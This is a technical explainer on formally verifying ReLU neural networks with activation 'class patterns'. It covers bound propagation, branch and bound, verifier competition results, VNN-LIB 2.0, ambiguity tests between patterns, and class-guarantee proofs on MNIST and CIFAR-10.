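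Zonotopes instead track dependencies by describing every neuron as a central value plus multiples of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. In the ball of radius 0.25 around (1, 0), the inputs are x₁ = 1 + 0.25e₁ and x₂ = 0.25e₂. Then C = 0.3 + 0.075e₁ − 0.175e₂, whose minimum is again 0.05. Weighted sums stay exact, but an unstable ReLU adds a new variable to cover the approximation error.

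Unlike a zonotope, a star set can represent an extra condition that links several shared variables, such as "b is on". *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) defines a star set as a centre plus multiples of chosen directions, where the multiples must satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Fixing a neuron as on or off adds one inequality to the list, provided the neuron's sum is linear in those multiples. So if a star set can describe an input region exactly, a star set can also describe exactly the part of that region where a closed pattern holds.

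### Splitting on neuron states

If the bounds are too loose, a verifier can pick an unstable neuron and treat its two states as separate cases. The triangle relaxation failed at radius 0.9 around (1, −1), with a lower bound of −0.08. Splitting on b gives two smaller problems:

- If b is off, then b = 0 and C = 0.5(x₁ − x₂). Its minimum over the ball is 0.1.
- If b is on, then b = x₁ + x₂ and C = 0.3x₁ − 0.7x₂. Its minimum is also 0.1.

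Class 1 wins in both cases, and every input in the ball falls into one of the two, so the original property holds. If one case had remained undecided, the verifier would have split it again on another neuron. Most modern verifiers combine bounds and splitting this way, a method called branch and bound. The method is complete if the bounds are sound and it splits on the neurons that remain unstable, because fixing the states of all these neurons leaves a linear program. But in the worst case, the number of cases doubles with each additional neuron it splits on.

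The splits form a tree. Its root is the original question with no neurons fixed, and each branch fixes the sign of one more neuron. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe each case in the tree by a list of neurons with fixed signs, which is an activation pattern. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues arrange patterns in the same kind of tree, with every neuron set to "either" at the root and every neuron fixed at the leaves.

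With a class pattern, part of the splitting is therefore already done. The pattern for the digit 0 fixes 751 neurons, so the verifier starts 751 splits below the root. It needs to split on a remaining neuron, of which there are 273, only if that neuron is still unstable under the other constraints and the bounds are too loose to decide the question.

Fixing neuron states in advance with a class pattern narrows what the proof covers. Branch and bound has to solve both halves of every split, while a class pattern keeps only one. On the four-neuron network, the pattern "a on, b off" reduces the question about the ball of radius 0.9 to the first case above. The proof then takes one step, but it no longer covers inputs such as (1.5, −0.5), which lies in the ball and switches b on.

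A question about a pattern region can also be harder at the start than one about a ball. In a small ball, the pixels can barely change, so many neurons are stable from the outset. A pattern alone lets every pixel take any value in its full range, so the first bounds are wide and the verifier has to use the fixed neurons to narrow them. Boxes use this information poorly, because they can cut off the negative part of an "on" neuron's range but cannot represent how being on also restricts combinations of inputs. The β in α,β-CROWN refers to a technique for including the constraints from splits in its linear bounds, and constraints from a pattern have the same form.

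Experiments by Ren and colleagues support the idea that fixing more neurons makes proofs easier. They recorded how α,β-CROWN's bound changed along the branches of its search trees for five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. The bound got worse in at most 3.4% of the steps on any network. It can get worse because the tool chooses new slopes after each split, so the new enclosure need not lie inside the old one. Because the bound rarely gets worse, the researchers fix several neurons at once, check the result, and search back for the point where the proof first succeeds. On 500 problems, this cut average running time by 17% to 30%.

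Elsaleh and colleagues save time across related questions instead. When Marabou finds that a combination of states is impossible, their extension stores the combination and skips it in later searches. On the four-neuron network, "c on, d on" would be such a combination. It remains impossible in any later question with the same or stricter constraints, so a combination ruled out for a coarse pattern is also ruled out for every finer version of it. This doesn't always work in reverse, because a coarser pattern covers more inputs. The experiments tested tasks such as finding the largest robust radius around an input, but not class patterns. Reuse made Marabou up to 1.9 times faster across the tasks tested.

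### Exact encodings with on/off variables

Another complete method leaves the splitting to general-purpose optimisation software. It gives each unstable neuron a variable p that must be either 0 or 1, and replaces the maximum with four linear constraints:

h ≥ z, h ≥ 0, h ≤ U·p and h ≤ z − L(1 − p).

If p is 1, the constraints force h to equal z, so the neuron is on. If p is 0, they force h to be zero. Because p must be 0 or 1, this exact encoding is a mixed-integer linear program. A class pattern sets p in advance for every neuron it fixes. If p can also take values between 0 and 1, the constraints become equivalent to the triangle relaxation, as Liao and colleagues prove.

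A program can also require whole numbers for just a few neurons. Liao and colleagues solve many small problems like this, working through the network neuron by neuron to tighten the bounds. They choose which neurons to encode exactly by first solving the fully relaxed problem and estimating from its solution how much relaxing each neuron loosens the bounds. This method needs about a sixth as many whole-number variables as an earlier selection rule to reach the same tightness. Their tool, Hybrid MILP, runs α,β-CROWN briefly to settle the easy questions, then uses the small problems for the rest.

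### What the tools can handle

The annual verification competition gives the broadest comparison of tools. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues) reports that α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2025. It won again in 2026, when it settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second with 3,108. NNV, the star-set tool, settled 1,991. Marabou, the verifier used in much of the work on class patterns, did not take part.

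The same competition gives a rough idea of how much splitting matters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds of the α-CROWN type, but never splits. It produced 544 proofs, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Part of the gap is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has results for fewer benchmarks.

The 94% success rate overstates what the tools can do on hard problems, because the organisers limit the total time for each benchmark and many questions are easy. Liao and colleagues chose harder questions. The table shows the share of images for which α,β-CROWN proved local robustness within 10 seconds and within 2,000 seconds. The third column shows the share that was correctly classified and withstood attack, which is the most any verifier could prove.

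| Network | ReLU neurons | Upper limit | 10 seconds | 2,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 layers of 100 | 500 | 90% | 33% | 40% |
| MNIST, 6 layers of 500 | 3,000 | 94% | 41% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 16,634 | 62% | 34% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 107,496 | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The largest network was the easiest to verify because its developers had trained it for that, though its accuracy was only 29%. On the smallest network, half of the images remained undecided even with 200 times as much time. With a limit of 10,000 seconds on that network, Marabou 2.0 proved 28% of the images, the full mixed-integer encoding 40% and another complete tool, NNenum, 49%. Hybrid MILP reduced the undecided share on the hard networks to between 8% and 15%, taking 46 to 420 seconds per image on average. The number of neurons is thus a poor guide to difficulty. A competition benchmark called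 ReluSplitter provides further evidence, since it rewrites networks to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

Training a network for verifiability does not prevent all timeouts. The proposer of a new benchmark in the 2026 competition first ran α,β-CROWN on six networks trained with a recent method of this kind, using 10,000 test images per network and a limit of 1,000 seconds. About 5% of the 60,000 questions timed out. The highest share was 14%, for a wide CIFAR-10 network with ε at 2/255.

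Methods that only compute bounds can handle far larger networks. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) speed them up by precomputing everything that depends only on a network's architecture and reusing it for every question. Their system, Scepter, completed a DeepPoly analysis of ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and of VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The earlier DeepPoly tools in the comparison completed networks of at most about 968,000 neurons. On networks that both could handle, Scepter was 5.7 times faster than the library that α,β-CROWN uses to compute bounds. The bounds from a completed analysis may still be too loose to prove anything.

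The main experiments on class patterns used much smaller networks. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* gave Marabou 10 minutes per question on MNIST networks with up to 1,536 neurons, and 30 minutes on a CIFAR-10 network with 2,568. In 2024, Geng and colleagues still considered a formal proof about their patterns impractical for VGG-19. Newer tools may be able to handle larger networks, since α,β-CROWN proved more than Marabou on the 500-neuron network in about a sixth of the time. But that comparison was made on balls, and a pattern region has a different shape, so the gain may not carry over.

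### Stating the question in a standard format

Switching to a newer tool requires a way to specify the pattern in its input. Most verifiers read the network from one file and the question from another, which is written in a language called VNN-LIB. In the first version of VNN-LIB, users can write constraints only on a network's inputs and outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) lists properties of hidden neurons among those that users cannot state in VNN-LIB without special tooling.

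The simplest way round this is to bypass the format and add the constraints through a tool's own programming interface, as the experiments with Marabou did. Another is to edit the network file so that the hidden sums become extra outputs, which the question can then constrain. Researchers have used a similar method for questions about several networks, merging them into one file before verification. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the merged file is no longer the one people run in practice. Editing the file has a further drawback for patterns, because a verifier that treats the hidden sums as ordinary outputs may not use them to fix neuron states, and would then lose the advantage that the pattern provides.

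Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard supports hidden layers directly. Daggitt (2025) announced it on 14 December in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. A new command, "declare-hidden", names the values at a chosen point inside the network. Roy and colleagues show an example that names 128 hidden values and requires the first to be at least 0.5. To state a class pattern, a user would name the sums before each ReLU layer and add one inequality per fixed neuron, requiring its sum to be above zero for "on" or at most zero for "off". The new version also allows strict inequalities, which would remove false alarms like (7, 3) in tools that support them. However, "declare-hidden" identifies the hidden values by their label in the network file, so exporting the network again with different labels would break the question.

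Adoption has been quick. Every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition was available in both the old and new versions, and Ladner and colleagues report that the tools could read most of the new files. Tools used the old version when they did not recognise a construct in the new one. This fallback does not work for patterns, which the old version cannot express, so users still need to check that their verifier accepts constraints on hidden neurons.

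## Checking that no input follows the patterns of two classes

A class pattern is only useful as evidence for its class if the inputs that follow it don't also follow another class's pattern. For two different classes i and j, the class patterns are ambiguous over a set of inputs X if

some input x in X follows both the pattern of i and the pattern of j.

The input set X might contain every possible list of numbers, or only the lists that form a valid image. A set of class patterns is unambiguous over X if no pair of them is ambiguous. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues also express this condition geometrically, requiring that the pattern regions of different classes not overlap. An input in an overlap would have conflicting predictions, because each pattern certifies a different class.

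The definition allows a class to have several patterns, as often happens with the decision trees of Gopinath and colleagues. On the four-neuron network, for example, "a on, b off" and "a on, b on, c on" both lead only to class 1. Patterns for the same class may also overlap, because they all lead to the same answer.

The real faults are ambiguity, where an input follows the patterns of two classes, and a failed class guarantee, where one class's pattern contains inputs that the network assigns to another class.

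### Testing a pair of patterns

With k classes there are k(k−1)/2 pairs to test, or 45 for the ten digits. The fastest test compares the marks of the two patterns and needs no verifier. If some neuron is on in one pattern and off in the other, no input can follow both, since a neuron has only one state for each input. On the four-neuron network, the counting method produced the patterns (on, either, on, off) for class 1 and (either, on, off, on) for class 2. These conflict at c and d, so no input follows both.

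If no neuron conflicts, the two patterns can be merged into one that carries the marks of both. An input follows the merged pattern exactly when it follows both originals, so the verifier only has to look for an input that follows the merged pattern. The class scores play no part in the search, which can end in three ways:

- The verifier finds an input, called a witness. If running the network on it confirms the neuron states, the pair is ambiguous.
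- The verifier proves that no such input exists, so the pair is unambiguous over the inputs it searched.
- The verifier runs out of time. The pair could still be either, and a single undecided pair leaves the whole set unproved.

An unambiguous pair stays unambiguous if either pattern becomes finer, and a witness remains a witness if either becomes coarser.

In the four-neuron network, some pairs of patterns share inputs and others do not. The patterns "a on" and "b on" are ambiguous because the input (1, 0) follows both. The merged pattern requires x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 0, so the overlap is the quarter of the plane where x₁ is greater than the absolute value of x₂. It includes inputs of class 1, such as (1, 0), inputs of class 2, such as (1, 0.9), and ties, such as (2, 1). A verifier that stops at the first witness would not measure the size of this overlap.

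The patterns "c on" and "d on" have no conflicting neuron either, but they are unambiguous, because c and d are never on together. A verifier can confirm this by adding the two conditions, 0.5a − 0.2b > 0 and −0.5a + 0.1b > 0. The sum is −0.1b > 0, which is impossible because b is never below zero.

An encoding without strict inequalities can produce a false alarm here. The conditions then add up to −0.1b ≥ 0, which holds when b = 0, and a must also be zero. A verifier could therefore return (−1, 0), which switches all four neurons off and follows neither pattern.

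Patterns from a single decision tree always pass the first test. Any two paths through the tree split at some neuron, which must be on for one path and off for the other, so their patterns conflict there. The same holds for trees that compare a neuron's value with a threshold, as Prophecy's can, because one path requires a value at or below the threshold and the other a value above it. This argument does not cover patterns from different trees. Gopinath and colleagues let users extract rules from every dense layer, and a rule from one layer may overlap with a rule for another class from a different layer.

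### Class guarantees rule out ambiguity

If the class guarantees for two patterns hold over the same set of inputs, no input in that set can follow both patterns. An input x that did would need both scoreᵢ(x) > scoreⱼ(x) and scoreⱼ(x) > scoreᵢ(x), which is impossible. Proving class guarantees for all ten digits over the same inputs therefore makes the 45 pair tests unnecessary.

The argument fails if the two guarantees cover different inputs. On the four-neuron network, every input within 0.1 of (1, −1) that follows "a on" gets class 1, and every input within 0.1 of (1, 1) that follows "b on" gets class 2. Both guarantees hold, but (1, 0) follows both patterns, because it is too far from either point for the guarantees to cover it. The same problem can arise with Prophecy, whose proofs cover a different range of pixel values for each rule. If a proof fails, the tool also narrows the region,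 first to the layer values of a single training image and finally to that image alone, where the proof is certain to succeed. Two proofs this narrow would show almost nothing about whether other inputs follow both patterns.

The strict inequalities are also needed to rule out ties. Gopinath and colleagues describe Prophecy's check as a search for an input where another class scores strictly higher, so finding none would still leave ties possible. On the four-neuron network, every input that follows "c off, d off" gives both classes a score of zero. This pattern would pass this check for both class 1 and class 2, so the two class patterns could be identical.

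An input that follows the patterns of both class i and class j shows that at least one of the two class guarantees is false. If the network assigns the input to class i, the guarantee for class j fails, and vice versa. If it assigns the input to a third class, both guarantees fail. A few quick searches for such inputs can therefore prevent a long attempt to prove a false guarantee.

### Unambiguous patterns can still be wrong

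The converse does not hold, as the patterns "a on" and "a off" showed. It still fails if we mark b as on in both patterns. They still conflict at a, so the pair is unambiguous. The pattern "a off, b on" has a guarantee for class 2, because with a at zero, d equals 0.1b, which is positive. But "a on, b on" contains both the input (1, 0), which gets class 1, and the input (1, 0.9), which gets class 2, so it can't have a guarantee for either class.

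If a pattern's region is empty, no input follows the pattern, so it also passes the ambiguity test and has a class guarantee for every class. Such patterns are possible whenever the agreement threshold δ is below 1, because the counting method decides each neuron separately. Suppose a class has the training inputs (−1, 0), (1, −1) and (1, 0.9), and δ is 0.6.

| Input | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
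| (−1, 0) | off | off | off | off |
| (1, −1) | on | off | on | off |
| (1, 0.9) | on | on | off | on |
| Class pattern | on | off | off | off |

At least two of the three inputs support each mark. But if a is on and b is off, then c computes 0.5a and must be on, so no input follows the whole pattern. A simple precaution is to check, before testing a pattern, that some training images follow it.

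### Results on MNIST

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues tested the MNIST class patterns for ambiguity at two agreement thresholds. At δ = 1.0, they could construct an input that follows both patterns for every pair of digits. At δ = 0.99, they proved every pair unambiguous, in some cases from a conflicting neuron and in others with the verifier Marabou. They do not report how many pairs needed Marabou.

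The result at δ = 1.0 has two consequences that the researchers do not spell out. First, since every pair of patterns has a shared input, no neuron is on for every training image of one digit and off for every training image of another. Second, each shared input refutes the class guarantee of at least one pattern in its pair, so at most one of the ten patterns can have a class guarantee over a set of inputs that includes all these shared inputs.

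The patterns at δ = 0.99 are unambiguous. Those at 0.95 and 0.90 contain all the same marks, so they are unambiguous too, and no further proofs are needed. The tests at 0.99 and 1.0 do not show where between these thresholds the patterns become ambiguous. Over that range, the number of images per digit that may differ from the pattern at a neuron goes from about 60 to zero.

An appendix to the same paper helps explain why a small change in δ has such a large effect by measuring how much of one digit's pattern also appears in another's. At δ = 1.0, each digit shares between 93% and 98% of its pattern with the digit it overlaps most. At δ = 0.99, the range is 83% to 91%. At δ = 0.5, where the counting rule gives every neuron a mark, the patterns of any two digits agree on 86% to 93% of the neurons. So on a network with 1,024 neurons, roughly 70 to 140 neurons are usually on for one digit and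 usually off for the other. None of them separates the two digits perfectly, but a single neuron that is on for 99% of one digit's images and off for 99% of the other's is enough to prove that no input follows both patterns at δ = 0.99.

These figures also suggest that the remaining questions are easier for a verifier to answer than class guarantees are to prove. At δ = 0.99, the patterns for 0 and 1 share about 610 marks. If none of their other marks conflicted, the merged pattern would leave about 138 neurons open, compared with 273 for the pattern for 0 alone.

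For VGG-19, which is too large for current proofs about patterns, Geng and colleagues offer visual evidence. They masked out the neurons that a class pattern leaves open and used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most affect a class's score. Grad-CAM highlighted different parts of the image for the patterns of different classes, which they take as a sign that the patterns are unambiguous. This is weak evidence, because two patterns could produce different highlights on every image tested and still share some other input. Comparing the two patterns' marks would give stronger evidence, since it takes one pass through 8,192 neurons and a single conflict proves that no input follows both patterns.

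### Two slips in the original paper

The non-ambiguity property holds trivially if one pattern has a neuron on and the other has it off, because one input cannot both activate and deactivate a neuron. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* gives this reason but mistakenly says that the property "doesn't hold" in this case. Its later use of "trivial cases" in the MNIST proofs also supports the correction.

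The other slip is a misprint in the six-neuron example that illustrated the agreement threshold. With + for on, − for off and * for "either", the printed patterns and the corrected one are:

| Pattern | Neuron states |
|---|---|
| Class 0 | (+, *, −, +, −, +) |
| Class 1, as printed | (*, +, −, +, −, *) |
| Class 1, corrected | (*, +, −, −, +, *) |

The correction follows from the training points, because all ten class 1 points have neuron 4 off and neuron 5 on, and none follows the printed pattern. Two class 0 points, with states (+, +, −, +, −, +), follow both the printed pattern and the class 0 pattern, so the misprint would make the example ambiguous. The corrected pattern conflicts with the class 0 pattern at neurons 4 and 5, so no input follows both.

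### Images that are unclear or mislabelled

An input is ambiguous between patterns when it follows the patterns of two classes, whether or not people could read it in two ways. A hastily written digit that might be a 4 or a 9 may follow one class pattern or none, and an input that looks like nothing recognizable may follow two.

Wrong labels further complicate the check. At δ = 1.0, the 10,000 MNIST test images include 208 cases of an image following the pattern of a digit other than its label. Geng, Le and colleagues dispute the labels of some test images, including 28 misclassified images of this kind, such as one labelled 7 that the network classifies as a 1. They do not report whether these images also follow the pattern of their own label, so the images do not necessarily follow the patterns of two classes.

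An independent check suggests that wrong labels explain only part of this. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged image to five people. A label was counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 10,000 |
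| Suspicious labels checked | 100 | 275 |
| Labels counted as wrong | 15 | 54 |
| Majority chose the algorithm's suggested label | 10 | 18 |
| Majority chose neither label | 3 | 4 |
| No majority | 2 | 32 |

Only 15 MNIST labels failed this check, so at least 13 of the 28 displayed images are not among them. There may be more label errors, because people saw only the images that the algorithm selected, but even several times 15 would not account for all 208 cases. On CIFAR-10, no answer won a majority for most of the doubtful images. For images like these, following no class pattern may be the best outcome.

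Label errors in the training set can cause ambiguity. *Confident Learning* (2019) reports blatant ones among the training images of MNIST, a dataset that researchers had mostly assumed was free of them. If a 1 is labeled 7, the pattern for 7 at δ = 1.0 loses every mark that this image contradicts. If the image's activations also resemble those of a typical 1, it may follow the patterns for both 1 and 7.

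In the four-neuron network, a single mislabelled training input can remove every constraint from a class pattern. Suppose class 2 has 99 training inputs that all switch b and d on and c off, while a varies, and one mislabelled input, (1, −1), that switches b and d off and c on. At δ = 1.0, the class pattern marks every neuron "either", so every input follows it and it is ambiguous with any pattern that some input can follow. At δ = 0.99, the other 99 inputs are enough to fix b, c and d, and the pattern is again (either, on, off, on).

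Geng, Le and colleagues would ideally like the patterns to be unambiguous and all images of a digit to follow that digit's pattern. They suggest that their patterns achieve this once the noisy images are set aside, but their figures don't support that. At δ = 1.0, nearly all test images follow the pattern of their label, but every pair of patterns is ambiguous. At δ = 0.99, the patterns are unambiguous, but about 22% of the test images don't follow their own digit's pattern, and label errors are far too rare to explain that.

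### Witnesses that look like no digit

A verifier searches all the inputs it has been told to consider, most of which look nothing like a digit. At the least, the search should be limited to valid pixel values. This can change the answer, as a small network in the appendix of *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* demonstrates. The network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and three hidden neurons. The pattern for one class marks a neuron p as on, and the pattern for the other marks a neuron q as off. The two neurons compute the sums

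p: 0.1x₁ − 0.6x₂

q: 4.2x₁ − 4.2x₂.

At (−1, −1) the sum for p is 0.5 and the sum for q is 0, so p is on, q is off and the input follows both patterns. The pair is therefore ambiguous over all real numbers. But p is on only if x₁ > 6x₂, and q is off only if x₁ ≤ x₂. Together these require 6x₂ < x₂, which is possible only if x₂ is negative, so no valid input follows both patterns.

The researchers' own query for this example limits both inputs to between 0 and 0.3. As written, it still has one solution, (0, 0). This is another false alarm, because p's sum is zero there, so p is off.

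A proof that no real-valued input follows both patterns also covers valid images, as does a conflict between marks. A witness found among all real-valued inputs, however, may fall outside the pixel limits. Even a witness within those limits may not be storable as a standard greyscale image, which has only 256 brightness levels. Rounding the witness to those levels and running the network again would show whether the rounded image still follows both patterns.

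A witness with valid pixel values may still not look like a digit. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) trained classifiers on MNIST images shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. They used Marabou to search for an image that the classifier would label as a 7, or as an 8, with low confidence. When they allowed any greyscale image, Marabou returned noise. They then placed a flow model in front of the classifier. This second network turns random numbers into images and can calculate how typical each image is. When they limited the search to the 1% most typical images under this model, the images Marabou returned looked like a 7 and an 8.

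The same technique could be used to look for shared inputs between class patterns, although Abu Zaid and colleagues did not test this. Any shared input it found would be more likely to matter in practice, but a proof would cover only images that are typical under the flow model. If that model represented handwritten digits poorly, the proof could miss real images that follow both patterns. The search might also be slow. In one of their experiments, Marabou reached its 200-second time limit on a region that ERAN, which only computes bounds, handled in 20 milliseconds.

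Whether a noise image matters depends on what the patterns are for. Among counterexamples to class guarantees, Geng, Le and colleagues treat a recognisable image as a genuine adversarial example and a "garbage" image as a reason to refine the pattern. The same distinction applies to inputs shared by two classes. A noise image that follows both patterns is a real failure if the patterns are meant to certify any input, but it may never cause a problem if only real digits will reach the network.

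Every pair of MNIST patterns is ambiguous at δ = 1.0, but at most about 2% of the test images can follow two patterns. An image that follows two must follow at least one for a class other than its label, and the test set contains only 208 such cases.

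## Proving that a pattern forces its class

A class guarantee links a pattern to the network's answer. For the pattern of class i and a set of inputs X, the verifier has to prove:

for every x in X that follows the pattern of i, and for every class j other than i, scoreᵢ(x) > scoreⱼ(x).

This formula replaces the ball in local robustness with a pattern region, so it needs no reference input. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* calls it the NAP robustness property, and Geng and colleagues described it as global robustness in 2024.

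The guarantee is that every input that follows the pattern gets class i. An input of class i need not follow the pattern, so the guarantee can hold even when hardly any images follow it.

### One query per rival class

The verifier takes the other classes one at a time. For each rival j, it searches for an input x in X that follows the pattern and has

scoreⱼ(x) ≥ scoreᵢ(x).

A pattern for one of the ten digits therefore takes nine queries. If none of them has a solution, the guarantee holds. Each query without a solution also proves on its own that the network never gives class j to an input that follows the pattern.

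To prove that the pattern "c on" forces class 1 in the four-neuron network, the verifier must rule out class 2, the only other class. It looks for an input with c > 0 and y₂ ≥ y₁. Since y₁ = c − d and y₂ = d − c, the second condition requires d ≥ c, so d must be on as well. But c and d are never on together, so no such input exists, and every input with c on is assigned class 1.

This proof needs more of the network than the proof for "c on, d off", which used only the last layer. Suppose a verifier starts at the second hidden layer and lets c be any positive number and d any non-negative number. It will find c = 1 and d = 2, which give y₁ = −1 and y₂ = 1, although no input produces those values. The proof succeeds if the verifier starts one layer earlier, at a and b, because it can then establish that c and d are never on together.

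As with ambiguity, a proof for one pattern also holds for any finer pattern, and a counterexample also holds for any coarser one. A proof for one set of inputs also holds for every subset of it, and a counterexample also holds for any larger set that contains the original. This can settle some questions on which a verifier timed out.

### Adding a ball around a reference input

The ball-restricted class guarantee limits the same claim to inputs near a reference input r that the network assigns to class i:

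for every x within distance ε of r that follows the pattern of i, and for every class j other than i, scoreᵢ(x) > scoreⱼ(x).

The restriction helps when the unrestricted guarantee is false or the verifier can neither prove nor disprove it. Geng, Le and colleagues recommend trying the largest ε first and reducing it as necessary. They combine a ball with a pattern because the ball keeps the search near a real image and the pattern removes part of the ball, which usually makes a proof possible at a larger radius.

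The pattern "a on" shows both effects in the four-neuron network. It has no unrestricted guarantee for class 1, because (4, 3) follows it and gets class 2. The reference input (1, −2) gets class 1. Without a pattern, the network is locally robust around this input only for ε below 1.5, because at 1.5 the ball reaches (−0.5, −0.5), where all four neurons are off and the scores tie. For inputs that follow the pattern, the guarantee holds up to ε = 2. In that ball x₂ is never positive, so x₁ + x₂ is at most x₁ − x₂, and b is at most a. When a is on, 0.5a − 0.2b is therefore at least 0.3a, which is above zero, so c is on and forces class 1. Beyond a radius of 2, the ball includes inputs with a small positive x₂, and some of them follow the pattern but have tied scores.

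The definition does not require the reference input to follow the pattern, so a guarantee can be proved even when it covers no inputs. For example, the network gives class 2 to (1, 0.9), where a is 0.1. In a ball of radius 0.04 around this input, a stays between 0.02 and 0.18, so no input there follows the pattern "a off, b on". The ball-restricted guarantee holds for class 2, but it would also hold for class 1. Anyone who relies on such a proof should first check that the reference input follows the pattern, which takes one run of the network.

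### Results on MNIST

Geng, Le and colleagues used two MNIST networks from the 2021 verification competition, one with four layers of 256 neurons and one with six, and gave Marabou 10 minutes per query. They began with the training image of a 1 that has an adversarial example only 0.2 away. The table lists the outcome for each rival digit.

| Inputs searched | Proved | Counterexample found | Timed out |
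|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius 0.2 | none | 0, 2, 8 | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 |
| Same ball, pattern at δ = 1.0 | 3, 6 | 0, 2, 8, 9 | 4, 5, 7 |
| Same ball, pattern at δ = 0.99 | all nine | none | none |
| Ball of radius 1, pattern at δ = 0.99 | all nine | none | none |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a ball of radius 1 contains every valid image. The guarantee in the last row is therefore unrestricted, and the network cannot classify any valid image that follows the pattern for 1 as another digit. It covers far more images than any ball that researchers had verified for this dataset.

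With the pattern at δ = 0.99, Marabou proved all nine queries over the whole image space, yet it timed out on six of the nine in the plain ball. The pattern fixes 745 neurons, so Marabou has far less splitting to do. The size of the input region is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof is. The pattern at δ = 1.0 fixes fewer neurons and does not exclude the adversarial examples, but it helped Marabou find a counterexample for the digit 9, a query that had timed out in the plain ball. That counterexample also lies in the plain ball, so the ball contains at least four kinds of adversarial example.

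Geng, Le and colleagues report an unrestricted guarantee only for the digit 1. For other digits, they restricted the inputs to balls around images from the competition. They chose seven cases in which the network was known not to be locally robust, six on the four-layer network and one on the six-layer network. Each case has nine other digits to rule out.

| Network's answer | ε = 0.05, δ = 1.0 | ε = 0.3, δ = 0.99 |
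|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 proved | 9 proved |
| 1 | 8 proved, 1 counterexample | 9 proved |
| 0 | 2 proved, 1 counterexample, 6 timeouts | 9 proved |
| 7 | 3 proved, 2 counterexamples, 4 timeouts | 9 proved |
| 9 | 6 proved, 2 counterexamples, 1 timeout | 3 proved, 1 counterexample, 5 timeouts |
| 1 | 5 proved, 4 counterexamples | 9 proved |
| 9 (six-layer network) | 9 timeouts | 9 proved |

Marabou proved the guarantee for all seven images at ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.99, and for six of them at ε = 0.3, which is six times the largest radius in the 2021 competition. The finer pattern made the clearest difference for the six-layer network, where every query timed out with the coarser pattern but succeeded with the finer one, even though the ball was six times as wide.

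The proofs show that none of the adversarial examples in the balls around the seven images follows the class pattern. The network still misclassifies those examples, so the images are still not locally robust. Some of the proofs could also be vacuous, because about 22% of MNIST test images do not follow their own digit's pattern at δ = 0.99, and the paper does not report whether these seven do.

In the one failure at ε = 0.3, Marabou found an input that follows the pattern for 9 but scores at least as high for 4 as for 9. Unless this is a false alarm caused by a neuron whose sum is exactly zero, it also rules out an unrestricted guarantee for the pattern for 9 on the four-layer network at δ = 0.99, so the success with the digit 1 does not extend to all ten digits at that threshold. A lower threshold might remove the counterexample, but it would leave out more real images.

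### Results on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 network with 2,568 neurons has no class pattern at δ = 1.0, so Geng, Le and colleagues used three lower thresholds. They gave Marabou 30 minutes per query and again selected seven images for which the competition's balls contain adversarial examples. The table gives the number of images for which Marabou completed the proof.

| Radius ε | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
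|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Each proof rules out only one incorrect class, because the researchers followed a competition benchmark that tests whether the network can mistake an image for the next class on the list. The three successful proofs at ε = 0.12 rule out truck for an image of a ship, horse for a frog, and ship for a horse. None of them rules out the other eight incorrect classes (the frog proof does not rule out deer, for example), so none is a full ball-restricted class guarantee.

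Four of the 63 queries timed out, but their answers follow from the other results. At δ = 0.95, Marabou timed out on the ship and the horse at ε = 0.024 but succeeded on both at ε = 0.12. A proof for the larger ball covers the smaller one, so the true count in the middle of the table is 4. The other two queries have counterexamples, which Marabou found in a smaller ball for one and with a finer pattern for the other.

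The counterexamples also refute some unrestricted guarantees on this network. At δ = 0.99, all seven images, each from a different class, have a counterexample within 0.12, so at least seven of the ten patterns fail to force their class. At δ = 0.90, the patterns for aeroplanes, cars, cats and trucks still fail. The image of a car gives the worst result, because at every radius and threshold Marabou found an input that follows the car pattern and scores at least as high for "bird" as for "car".

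Geng, Le and colleagues point out that a ball of radius 0.12 has 10³⁰⁷² times the volume of one of radius 0.012, since it is ten times as wide for each of the 3,072 numbers that make up an image. But the proofs cover only the part of the ball where the pattern holds, which may be far smaller. Empty proofs are a greater risk here than on MNIST with δ = 0.99, because a lower threshold leaves more images outside their own pattern.

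### Earlier proofs for many small patterns

Proofs that an activation pattern forces a digit date back to 2019. Gopinath and colleagues used an MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons, which came with the verifier Reluplex and was small enough for it to handle. Of the 30 patterns they list, 22 are closed patterns built from single images, and the other eight were learned with decision trees. Seven of those eight fix neurons in later layers without fixing every neuron that feeds into them, and the eighth fixes the whole first layer.

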